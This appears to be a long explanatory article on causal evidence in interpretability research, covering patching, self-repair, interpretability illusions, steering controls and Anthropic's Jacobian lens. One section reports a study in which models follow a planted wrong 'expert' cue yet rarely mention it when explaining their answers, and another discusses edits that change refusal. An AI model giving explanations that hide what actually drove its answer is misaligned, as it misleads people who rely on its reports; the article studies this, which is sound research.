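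Their example is an imaginary network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary. Denoising the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron brings "Prize" back because the value copied from the clean run already contains the results of every earlier step, so this doesn't show that the neuron could produce "Prize" without those steps. The same applies to the bit s in the three same-or-different programs, since it is both necessary and sufficient for the answer in all of them.

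A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that researchers think produces a behaviour. They can strengthen the case for a circuit by combining tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for evidence that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

### Two components that do the same job

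Neither direction is enough alone when components are redundant. Suppose A₁ and A₂ both output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the score of the right answer is

score = 4 × min(1, A₁ + A₂).

The next step adds the two outputs but can't go above 1, so either component is enough.

| Experiment | No edit | Edit A₁ | Edit A₂ | Edit both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising: clean prompt, edited components set to 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
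| Denoising: corrupted prompt, edited components set to 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Noising one component at a time does not change the score, because either one is enough on its own. A researcher who ran only this test would discard both components, although noising both together lowers the score by 4. Denoising one at a time shows an effect for each. If the next step needed both components, with score = 4 × max(0, A₁ + A₂ − 1), noising either one would lower the score, but denoising only one would have no effect.

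Philosophers call the first case *overdetermination*. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle would have broken if only one of them had thrown. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that ablating components one at a time will systematically miss such causes. Testing every combination is impractical (1,024 attention heads form 523,776 pairs), so Mueller recommends both removing components that are active and activating those that are not. How often overdetermination occurs is unclear. Mueller knew of no demonstration of such complete redundancy in a large language model. More often, each component adds something to the score, and removing it noticeably lowers the score.

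### When the rest of the network responds

There is better evidence for a related problem, which is that removing one component changes what the others do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this by separating a layer's *direct effect* from its *total effect*. The direct effect is what the layer's output contributes to the answer's score with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers react. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since later layers may depend on the missing output.

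McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. The score usually fell by less than the ablated layer had directly contributed. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late layers that had been lowering the leading answer's score now lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score, so a layer that directly contributed 10 points might appear to contribute only 3.

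Rushing and Nanda found the same behaviour, known as *self-repair*, for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right word's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. The rescaling of the final activation accounted for perhaps 30 per cent of it, and Rushing and Nanda doubted that any single mechanism would explain the rest.

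Ahmad and colleagues think that one does, and that "repair" is the wrong word for it. Suppose one component adds 1.0 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first also removes the reason for the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. The second component looks as if it had come to the rescue, although it has followed the same rule throughout. To test this, they asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. They set these neurons to a range of doses and measured how much each later component r contributed to the right answer:

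contribution of r = own + γλ,

where "own" is a constant and γ is a fixed slope. A backup that switched on only when the signal disappeared would produce a bend in this line. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and for 52 of them it was negative, which means that they opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91.

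The evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task and from components chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth. Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Small on the task in which researchers first saw backup heads, completing a sentence with the right person's name. Seven of the ten heads that could respond followed the line, all with negative slopes, so some heads may still be real backups. If a component has a true backup, its total effect can be small even though the network normally relies on it. A small total effect is the correct net contribution when the component has a counterweight instead, but it is the sum of two larger contributions that nearly cancel.

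Researchers can look for backups by removing what they have found and searching again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models handle the difference between living and non-living things. Its second search found no compact circuit that could reproduce the behaviour, but it could have missed a backup spread thinly over many components.

A can also cause B, and B cause C, without A causing C. Mueller gives the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder didn't save the hiker's life. The same is true when B = A and C = B − A. Raising A by 1 raises B by 1, and raising B alone raises C by 1, but raising A leaves C at zero because A's direct effect on C cancels its effect through B.

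A search that keeps only components with an effect on the final output will miss A and therefore part of the explanation of B. This happened with a small language model that writes "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. Earlier researchers had found an internal value that responds to counting sequences, but their circuit included none of its inputs. Mueller repeated the search with that value as the output and found the kind of intermediate steps that an algorithmic claim needs. Detectors for particular numbers fed detectors for lists of numbers and then detectors for increasing sequences.

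### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

If an intervention locates the part of a network that holds a fact, one would expect that part to be the best place to change the fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues relied on this idea to develop ROME, which edits the weights of one layer so that a model gives a new answer. They chose the layer by causal tracing, a form of denoising. The researcher adds random noise to the subject of a prompt until the model stops giving the original answer, then restores the clean activations a few layers at a time to see which layers recover it.

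Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked the assumption for each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in how well an edit worked. Adding the tracing result for that fact and layer raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13).

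Hase and colleagues found that ROME succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variance. They suggest this is because a model builds up information gradually over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They still regard tracing as informative about where activations carry a fact, which they see as a different question from which layer to edit.

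Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that fill in blanked-out words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with high tracing scores were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing worked well over a much wider range of layers. These figures compare whole layers, so even the 0.98 correlation doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues' finding about individual facts. Finer localisation may be more useful. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that choosing individual neurons gave better edits than methods based on causal tracing, which tended to disturb similar facts that should have stayed the same.

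Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful edit shows that the researcher has found where a behaviour is located. They studied a method that makes a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the ones from which a probe can best tell true answers from false. With the standard steering vectors, these heads worked far better than 16 random ones, which appears to be good evidence that truthfulness is located there. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set, the random heads did as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as training the whole model to be truthful. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had scored well on the probe.

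The probe's heads kept a slight advantage when Wang and Veitch measured which of several fixed answers the model preferred, instead of what it wrote. So the choice of measure matters here too, and the heads may have some connection with what the model "knows". But a successful edit shows only that a change at that place can produce the behaviour. The unedited network may produce it somewhere else. Knowing where a computation happens may also tell us little about its steps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) followed circuits through the training of language models and found that individual components changed while the algorithm stayed the same.

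### Three levels of causal claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and evidence at one level does not in general settle questions at the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this scheme to interpretability in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, with refusal as their main example.

| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it leaves open |
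|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | One can read refusal off this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Edits here change refusal under the conditions tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | The model answered this harmful prompt. Which edit would have made it refuse? | That edit would have changed this run | Whether it would change other runs |

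Probes and similarity scores belong to the first level, and ablation, patching and steering to the second. The third level concerns individual cases, which an average effect doesn't determine. If an edit makes a model refuse 80 of 100 harmful prompts that it used to answer, the average doesn't show which 20 it still answers, or what an edit twice as strong would do to one of them. Answering such questions without running the edit requires a model of how the parts of the network interact.

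Joshi and colleagues say that computing a counterfactual requires inferring the hidden conditions behind an observed run, making the change, and predicting the result with those conditions held fixed. They argue that ordinary patching does only the second step. This seems too strict for a trained network, because once the weights and prompt are fixed and random sampling is turned off, there are no hidden conditions left to infer. A researcher can run "The Eiffel Tower is in" with the layer-5 activation from "The Colosseum is in" and read the answer. McGrath and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers, unlike almost everyone else who studies causes, know every parameter of their causal system.

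The third level remains difficult for edits that nobody has run and for questions about concepts. Nobody can answer "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" without knowing which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm and changes nothing else. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers as an open problem.

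They also compared claims with evidence in 50 interpretability papers. Roughly half of the 186 claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. They judged this partly from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure reflects researchers' word choice as well as their reasoning.

### What an effect explains

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward developed *interventionism*, an influential view on which a known effect is already an explanation. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while other relevant variables stay fixed. To explain Y is to give a relationship that holds under a range of such interventions, which lets us say what would have happened if things had been different. The explanation need not mention every step between X and Y. However, Woodward requires that the intervention affect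 Y only through X, and edits to activations don't always meet this condition.

By this standard, "the program printed 'same' because s was 1" is a true explanation, and it supports a correct prediction about what happens if s is 0. But it is shallow, because it answers so few questions. On this view, explanations vary in depth. A single ablation shows what happens at one dose, whereas the straight line that Ahmad and colleagues fitted covers every dose from −1 to 1. The experiments also show that this explanation stops working beyond −1, where the response levels off.

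Interventionism therefore draws no sharp boundary between finding a cause and finding an algorithm. Knowing the algorithm lets us answer many more what-if questions than knowing a cause does, including questions about intermediate variables. Program 2 subtracts, so forcing a − b to 0 on the pair (2, 1) would make it print "same". Program 3 has no such variable, but changing its table's entry for (2, 1) would reverse the answer for that pair only.

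## Can an intervention work for reasons unrelated to the variable it names?

Woodward requires that an intervention affect the outcome only through the variable in question, which is hard to check inside a network. Suppose a researcher patches along a direction labelled "the subject is plural" and the model switches from "is" to "are". The direction may encode the subject's number. But the edit may also have affected the output through a route the model doesn't normally use, or patching along many other directions may have much the same effect.

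### How two inactive parts make a working direction

Take a layer with two units. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but the next layer ignores it. The second would push the answer towards "are" if it rose, but it stays at 0 on every real input. This layer therefore has no influence on the verb. Now patch from a plural sentence, with activation (1, 0), into a singular one, with activation (−1, 0), along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

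1. The dot product with v is 1/√2 for the plural sentence and −1/√2 for the singular one, a difference of √2.
2. The patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to the singular activation.
3. The result is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second unit has risen from 0 to 1, so the model answers "are".

| What the patch copies | Activation afterwards | Second unit | Effect on the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | (1, 0) | 0 | None |
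| Second unit | (−1, 0) | 0 | None |
| Both units | (1, 0) | 0 | None |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 | Switches to "are" |

The direction matches the concept because of the first unit and affects the output because of the second. Makelov, Lange and Nanda call a part like the first unit *causally disconnected* and a part like the second *dormant* in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). They call the apparent success of such a patch an interpretability illusion.

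A transformer has room for many of these directions. Each layer of GPT-2 Small has a block of 3,072 units, known as an MLP, and a matrix turns their outputs into only 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the block's activation space, three quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on anything downstream.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in a task where the model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 Small tracks whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. To find a direction for this order, they used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the output that a hypothesis predicts. They then measured the percentage of the right name's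 logit lead over the wrong name that each patch removed. If a patch removes more than 100 per cent of the lead, the wrong name is ahead on average.

| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Running total after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the direction's effect depends on its disconnected part, which cannot influence the output by itself, and copying the whole activation slightly increases the model's preference for the right name. The direction in the running total passes both checks. (For the running total, "disconnected" means having no effect on the three attention heads that mainly use this information.) Makelov and colleagues tested all directions on sentences with new names and wording, so overfitting to particular sentences doesn't explain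 the difference.

The illusion may also explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME can edit a fact at almost any layer. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention almost completely stopped working. Such an edit can create a new pathway to the edited answer, even in a layer that never stored the original one.

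### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the team behind DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these cases as facts about how networks distribute information over many units. They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Patching along the MLP direction made the model give the wrong name only 4.2 per cent of the time, although it normally gets 91.6 per cent of these sentences right. They take this to mean that the search found nothing. They point out that a patch can remove half of the right name's lead over the wrong one without changing any answer, for instance by lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025.

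Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Several components usually contribute to the same signal, so three with effects of this size could together change the answer. Researchers could also be misled despite the low figure, because many report the share of the lead and would count 46.7 per cent as a success.

Wu and colleagues have a better case against the experiments on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained to change the answer to one prompt from "Paris" to "Rome" needs only to produce "Rome", and many directions can probably do that. This objection doesn't apply to the experiments on names.

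Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because a good direction can fail it. Their example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper. For an input x, its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output to 5. But some combined changes to the second and third units don't affect the output. When Wu and colleagues removed this disconnected part from the third unit's direction, the patch changed the output only to 1.8.

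That number depends on leaving the trimmed direction at its reduced length. Scaling it back up to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, makes the output 5 again. But the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 when trimmed and rescaled, because this network's output depends on only one combination of the units, and trimming reduces both directions to that combination. The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP outputs 768 numbers and different directions remain different after trimming.

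The main disagreement is about what counts as part of the network's computation. In the two-unit example, let a be the dot product of the activation with (1, 1)/√2 and b its dot product with (1, −1)/√2. The second unit then equals (a − b)/√2, and on real inputs a and b are always equal. One could say that the layer has two variables that both track the subject's number and cancel in the second unit, and that the patch changes one without the other. The arithmetic is equally consistent with either description.

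Makelov and colleagues accept this, and admit that nobody has defined the "true" explanation that would make another one illusory. They still think the cancelling description is unlikely for GPT-2. They expect to find such a direction in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate, and they found one even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. It would be surprising if all of these layers took part in the task. Cancellation does occur in networks, for example between the opposing components that Ahmad and colleagues studied, but in that case researchers could see the two contributions separately in ordinary runs.

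### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, address a more general form of the puzzle, which is that directions trained with DAS often change the output more than copying the whole activation does. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations, and let g be the gradient, which lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each unit. For small changes, patching along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

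effect of d = (g · d)(d · Δ).

If we split the activation into directions at right angles, their effects add up to g · Δ, the effect of copying the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the others' combined effect is in the opposite direction. In the two-unit example, Δ = (2, 0) and g = (0, 1). The direction (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of 1 and (1, −1)/√2 has an effect of −1, so they add up to g · Δ = 0.

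An excess is possible even when the activation does carry the concept to the output. If Δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), copying everything has an effect of 1, and so does patching along the first coordinate, which contains the entire difference. But the direction halfway between Δ and g gives 1.207, and the one at right angles to it gives −0.207. If θ is the angle between g and Δ and is less than 90 degrees, the largest effect of a single direction is

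½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole. At 80 degrees this is about 3.4.

DAS is usually trained with an objective that keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer, which favours directions with a larger effect than changing the input would have. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. On a task with film reviews, the trained directions had 2.0 to 4.8 times that effect in six small models. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of the real input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. In earlier layers, directions trained with the usual objective even had effects at places where copying the whole activation had no detectable effect.

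A larger effect from a trained direction is therefore not stronger evidence that the direction carries the concept. This supports comparing each direction with the whole activation, as Makelov and colleagues do. That comparison doesn't refute the cancelling description, since copying the whole activation can't reveal two parts that cancel. Another precaution is to choose directions without using their effects. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into parts that carry as little information about one another as possible. Such a method would avoid the split in the two-unit example, where a determines b completely.

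### Activations that no input produces

The patched activation (0, 1) in the two-unit example never occurs on a real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions commonly produce such activations. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41 from the centre. For any shape except a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, at least one pair of activations will give a point outside the shape in this way.

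Grant and colleagues then examined three common methods in language models: adding a difference of means, replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rebuilds activations from a list of features), and a version of DAS. They measured the divergence with the *earth mover's distance*, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. With all three methods, the edited activations were further from natural activations than natural activations were from one another.

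Some of this divergence is harmless. A change that later layers ignore can't affect the output. A new combination of values is also harmless if the network processes it in the usual way. Suppose variable A is normally 3 when variable B is high and 1 when B is low, and later layers respond only to whether A is positive. Patching can combine a high B with an A of 1, which no input does, but A is still positive, so the network produces the right output through its usual mechanism.

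Divergence harms an explanation when it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a network has two natural activations for class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two for class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The next layer has three units, and the network answers A if any of them is active. The third unit adds the first two coordinates, subtracts the other two, and is active only if the result is positive. The results for the four natural activations are 0, 0, −1 and −2, so none of them activates the third unit.

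The difference of means from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit now computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The network outputs A, as the researcher predicted, but only because of a unit that real members of A never activate. The same edit can also have side effects in some contexts only. In an extended version of the network, it produces A in one context, but in another it produces a third class, C, which the unedited network would not output there.

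As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited activation to the nearest point between natural ones. Here that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the third unit is inactive and the network no longer outputs A. They take this as confirmation that the original effect came from the hidden pathway. But the point is also the average of the two natural activations for A, and the network doesn't classify it as A, so an activation can lie between natural ones without being natural itself.

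They also changed how DAS learns. For each patch, they averaged natural activations that have the variable values the patch should produce, and added a penalty for patched activations far from that average. In a language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the patches less accurate. A modified version applies the penalty only to the dimensions that DAS has matched to a variable, and it can replace the usual objective. In an artificial task with ten classes, this version lowered the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 99.9 per cent, compared with 99.7. The directions it found also worked better on classes held out of training.

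The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to tell the two apart. They tested the modified version only in simple artificial settings.

Steering can have the same problem when natural activations lie along a curve but the steering moves them in a straight line. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), straight-line steering pushed a model's predictions away from the distributions it was supposed to produce, and steering along the curve kept them much closer. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses a similar method that keeps every edited activation on a fitted surface.

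Researchers can also check how unusual the edited activations are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that after its edits to the model Gemma 3, the activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and nearly the same length. Edits at the next position in the text disturbed the activations about as much but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence. This is good evidence that general disruption did not cause the effect, but weaker evidence against a hidden pathway, because changing one dormant coordinate out of thousands may hardly affect the cosine.

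### Random and scrambled directions

To test whether an effect is specific to a direction, researchers compare it with a *null control*, the same intervention with the variable of interest removed. The simplest is a random direction of the same length. One random direction isn't enough, because random directions can also have effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the random control shifted the measured behaviour by 7 to 8 percentage points at high strengths, although the tested direction still moved it 18 to 34 points further.

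A stricter null keeps the researcher's examples and procedure but scrambles the labels. If the direction is a difference of means over pairs of texts, the researcher randomly chooses which text in each pair counts as having the concept, then recomputes the direction. The scrambled direction comes from the same activations, so it should also produce any effect that the procedure produces regardless of the labels.

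Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compared both kinds of null with a direction that makes the model Qwen3-14B less inclined to agree with users who are wrong. They adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. Random directions had, on average, 26.5 per cent of the real direction's effect, and none of the 320 matched it. Four of the 320 scrambled directions exceeded it, which was enough for the real direction to fail the strict test set in advance.

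All four had a cosine above 0.8 with the real direction, and about a quarter of all scrambled directions had a cosine above 0.5. Suppose the differences between the texts in four pairs are (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1), which add up to (8, 0). Swapping the two texts in the first pair changes the sum to (4, −2), which is shorter but has a cosine of 0.89 with the original, and adjusting the strength makes up for the lost length. If most of the differences lie along one line, scrambling often gives a direction close to that line, and using more pairs doesn't help.

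A direction that beats random ones may therefore have many neighbours that work nearly as well. If a direction fails to beat scrambled ones, the scrambled ones may have been nearly identical to it. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines along with the test.

Directions can pass all of these tests. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), steering had an average gain of 0.124 on the intended behaviour, while random directions, scrambled directions, and directions matched for their effect on unrelated text had gains near zero. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the direction is the model's only representation of the behaviour.

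### A hint that models follow and rarely mention

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, applied these controls to a case with a known cause. The aim was to test whether a language model explains an answer by going back to whatever led it there or just by making up a plausible reason. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions began with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. In three models, this cue raised the rate of answering X by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen X, two of the models mentioned the expert less than 2 per cent of the time, and the third did so 6.4 per cent of the time.

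Silence doesn't show that the cue played no part in the explanation, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models. The paper sums up the difficulty in a chain of properties that researchers often confuse:

present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used.

The cue is *present* if the activations show which option it named. It is *attributed* if a measurement assigns most of an effect to a few components, and *perturbable* if patching those components' activations changes the output. It is *causally used* only if the output depends on which option the cue named. A cue can be attributed and perturbable without being causally used, because a component may matter for producing any fluent sentence, and activations patched in from another run may disrupt the model whatever information they carry.

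A patching experiment shows the difference between the last two. Copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation had an effect of 0.194 on the explanation's first word, on a scale where actually changing the cue has an effect of 1. Copying them from a run in which the cue named another option had an effect of 0.189. Patching could therefore perturb the explanation, but the effect hardly depended on which option the cue named. Part of the effect came from misaligned positions in the text. After Eftekharizadeh corrected the alignment, the difference between the two cues was indistinguishable from zero.

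In the main experiment, Eftekharizadeh estimated how a cue naming each option shifts the activation at the end of the question, and took the difference between the shifts for two options as the direction for that pair. On new questions, these estimates predicted the change in activation with an R² of about 0.95 in Llama-3.2-3B. Two interventions tested whether the explanation used this information. One erased the activation's component along the direction, and the other replaced that component with its value under the other cue.

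| Model | Effect of cue on answers | R² | Largest reliable effect on the explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 0.94 | None | Fails |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 0.97 | About 0.01% of a real change of cue | Fails |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.96 | 0.28% | Fails |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 0.94 | 0.05% | Passes with one intervention |

The result for Llama-3.2-3B would have looked positive with a weaker control. Its direction reliably had a larger effect than a random one matched to the spread of natural activations. But directions that Eftekharizadeh fitted with scrambled option labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, and the rule set in advance required this share to be clearly below half. Some of these directions may have resembled the real one, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment, so the figure doesn't prove that the labels contributed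 only the remainder. The effect was also tiny. A direction that captured the cue almost perfectly moved the explanation less than a third of one per cent as far as a real change of cue does.

Eftekharizadeh also measured the size of every edit, because two directions of the same length can produce edits of very different sizes. If the activation is (10, 1), erasing its component along (1, 0) removes 10, while erasing the one along (0, 1) removes 1. Erasing along a unit vector v changes the activation h by |h · v|, and replacing changes it by |(h′ − h) · v|, where h′ is the activation under the other cue. In Llama-3.2-3B, the typical edit with a scrambled direction was 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as with the real one, so a difference in size doesn't explain why the scrambled directions did so well.

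The audit makes the one pass harder to interpret. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the component had a small but reliable effect, and it met the rule against both nulls. But the edit along the real direction was nearly three times as large as along the scrambled ones and about twelve times as large as along the random ones. A larger edit could have a larger effect whatever the direction means. A second weakness applies to all four models. The explanation is always for X, so changing the cue from X to another option also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer. The model might be responding to the disagreement rather than to the option the expert named. Eftekharizadeh reports the result as a pass, along with both alternative explanations.

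Eftekharizadeh concludes that causal use is "not established" for the three failures, which is weaker than saying that the explanations don't use the cue. Each intervention changed one direction at one position in one layer, so the explanation could still depend on the cue through another layer, several positions together, or a code that no single direction captures. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to read, to avoid searching for one where the intervention happened to work. In Llama-3.2-3B this was layer 2, where the activations are still close to the words of the prompt, and the model may use the information much later.

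## What do the Jacobian-lens experiments show about how Claude reasons?

Each of Eftekharizadeh's directions stood for a single pair of answer options. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, released the *Jacobian lens*, a method that gives every word in a model's vocabulary its own direction at every layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use the same directions to score and edit Claude's activations, and draw conclusions from the results about how Claude reasons.

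### How the lens turns an activation into words

A language model's vocabulary consists of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. After the last layer, the model computes each token's logit by taking the dot product of the final activation with a fixed vector for that token. These vectors form the *unembedding matrix*, W. Earlier layers may hold the same information in different coordinates, so before applying W to an earlier activation, one has to know how changes at that layer affect the final activation.

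The *Jacobian* contains this information. If one adds a tiny amount to one unit at some layer, every unit of the final activation changes slightly, both at the same position in the text and at later positions. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change, with a row for every final unit and a column for every unit at the earlier layer. It differs from one prompt and position to the next. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over the positions of the change, over the positions of its effect, and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text. This leaves a single matrix J for each layer, and the scores for an activation h are

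scores = W J h,

apart from a rescaling of Jh. Each row of WJ is the direction for one token, and the token's score is the dot product of that direction with h. Ranking the scores gives a list of words for each layer and position.

Several choices go into these scores:

- The Jacobian describes very small changes, but the researchers use the directions to make large ones.
- Averaging keeps only what different contexts have in common. If adding 1 to a unit raises the logit of "spider" by 3 in half of all contexts and by 1 in the other half, the unit's entry in the "spider" direction is 2. If the effects are 3 and −3, the entry is 0, although the unit matters in every context.
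- Only single tokens have directions. "Photosynthesis" consists of several tokens, so the best the lens can show is "phot".
- There are more token directions than dimensions, so one could write any activation as a combination of them in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the set of points that one can reach by adding positive multiples of at most k directions. They usually choose a k of 25 or less and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. The nearest such point to an activation is its J-space component, which never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance.

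### What follows from the construction

If v is the direction for "Rugby", adding a small multiple αv to an activation raises the logit of "Rugby" by about α(v · v), averaged over contexts and later positions. This would be true in any network because v · v is always positive, so no experiment is needed to show it.

The main intervention *swaps* two token directions. Gurnee and colleagues write the relevant part of the activation as a combination of the two directions, exchange the two coefficients, and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose the directions are (1, 0, 0) for "Soccer" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "Rugby", and the activation is (5, 0, 7). The swap changes the coefficients from 5 and 0 to 0 and 5, so the activation becomes 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 7) = (3, 4, 7). The score for "Soccer" falls from 5 to 3, and the score for "Rugby" rises from 3 to 5.

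| Swap | Change in the output | Result over many trials | Algorithmic claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer to Rugby | Claude names the other sport | New item among the top five answers in 88% of trials | The answer depends on a late value |
| Spider to ant | "8" legs becomes "6" | New answer ranked first in 70% of trials | A later step reads an intermediate value |
| France to China | New capital, language, continent and currency | New answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials | Several later steps respond to the same edit |
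| Spanish to French | Claude names French but goes on writing Spanish | Almost every trial, on eight passages | Naming a language depends on a value that writing in it does not |

In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" is high on the lens's list just before the answer, and swapping it for "Rugby" makes Claude answer "Rugby". Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), argues that editing a mere scoreboard of a decision made elsewhere would have changed nothing. But the lens builds its directions from effects on the output, so it could hardly have found a mere scoreboard. The swap therefore mainly confirms that the lens works as designed. It shows that the answer depends on a late value, like the bit s in the same-or-different programs, but not how Claude chose soccer.

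The result of a variant of this experiment follows even less from how the direction was constructed. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the "lightning" direction while Claude read this message. Claude mentioned lightning only when it reached the point in its reply where it had to name the thought. An average over contexts can't predict this timing.

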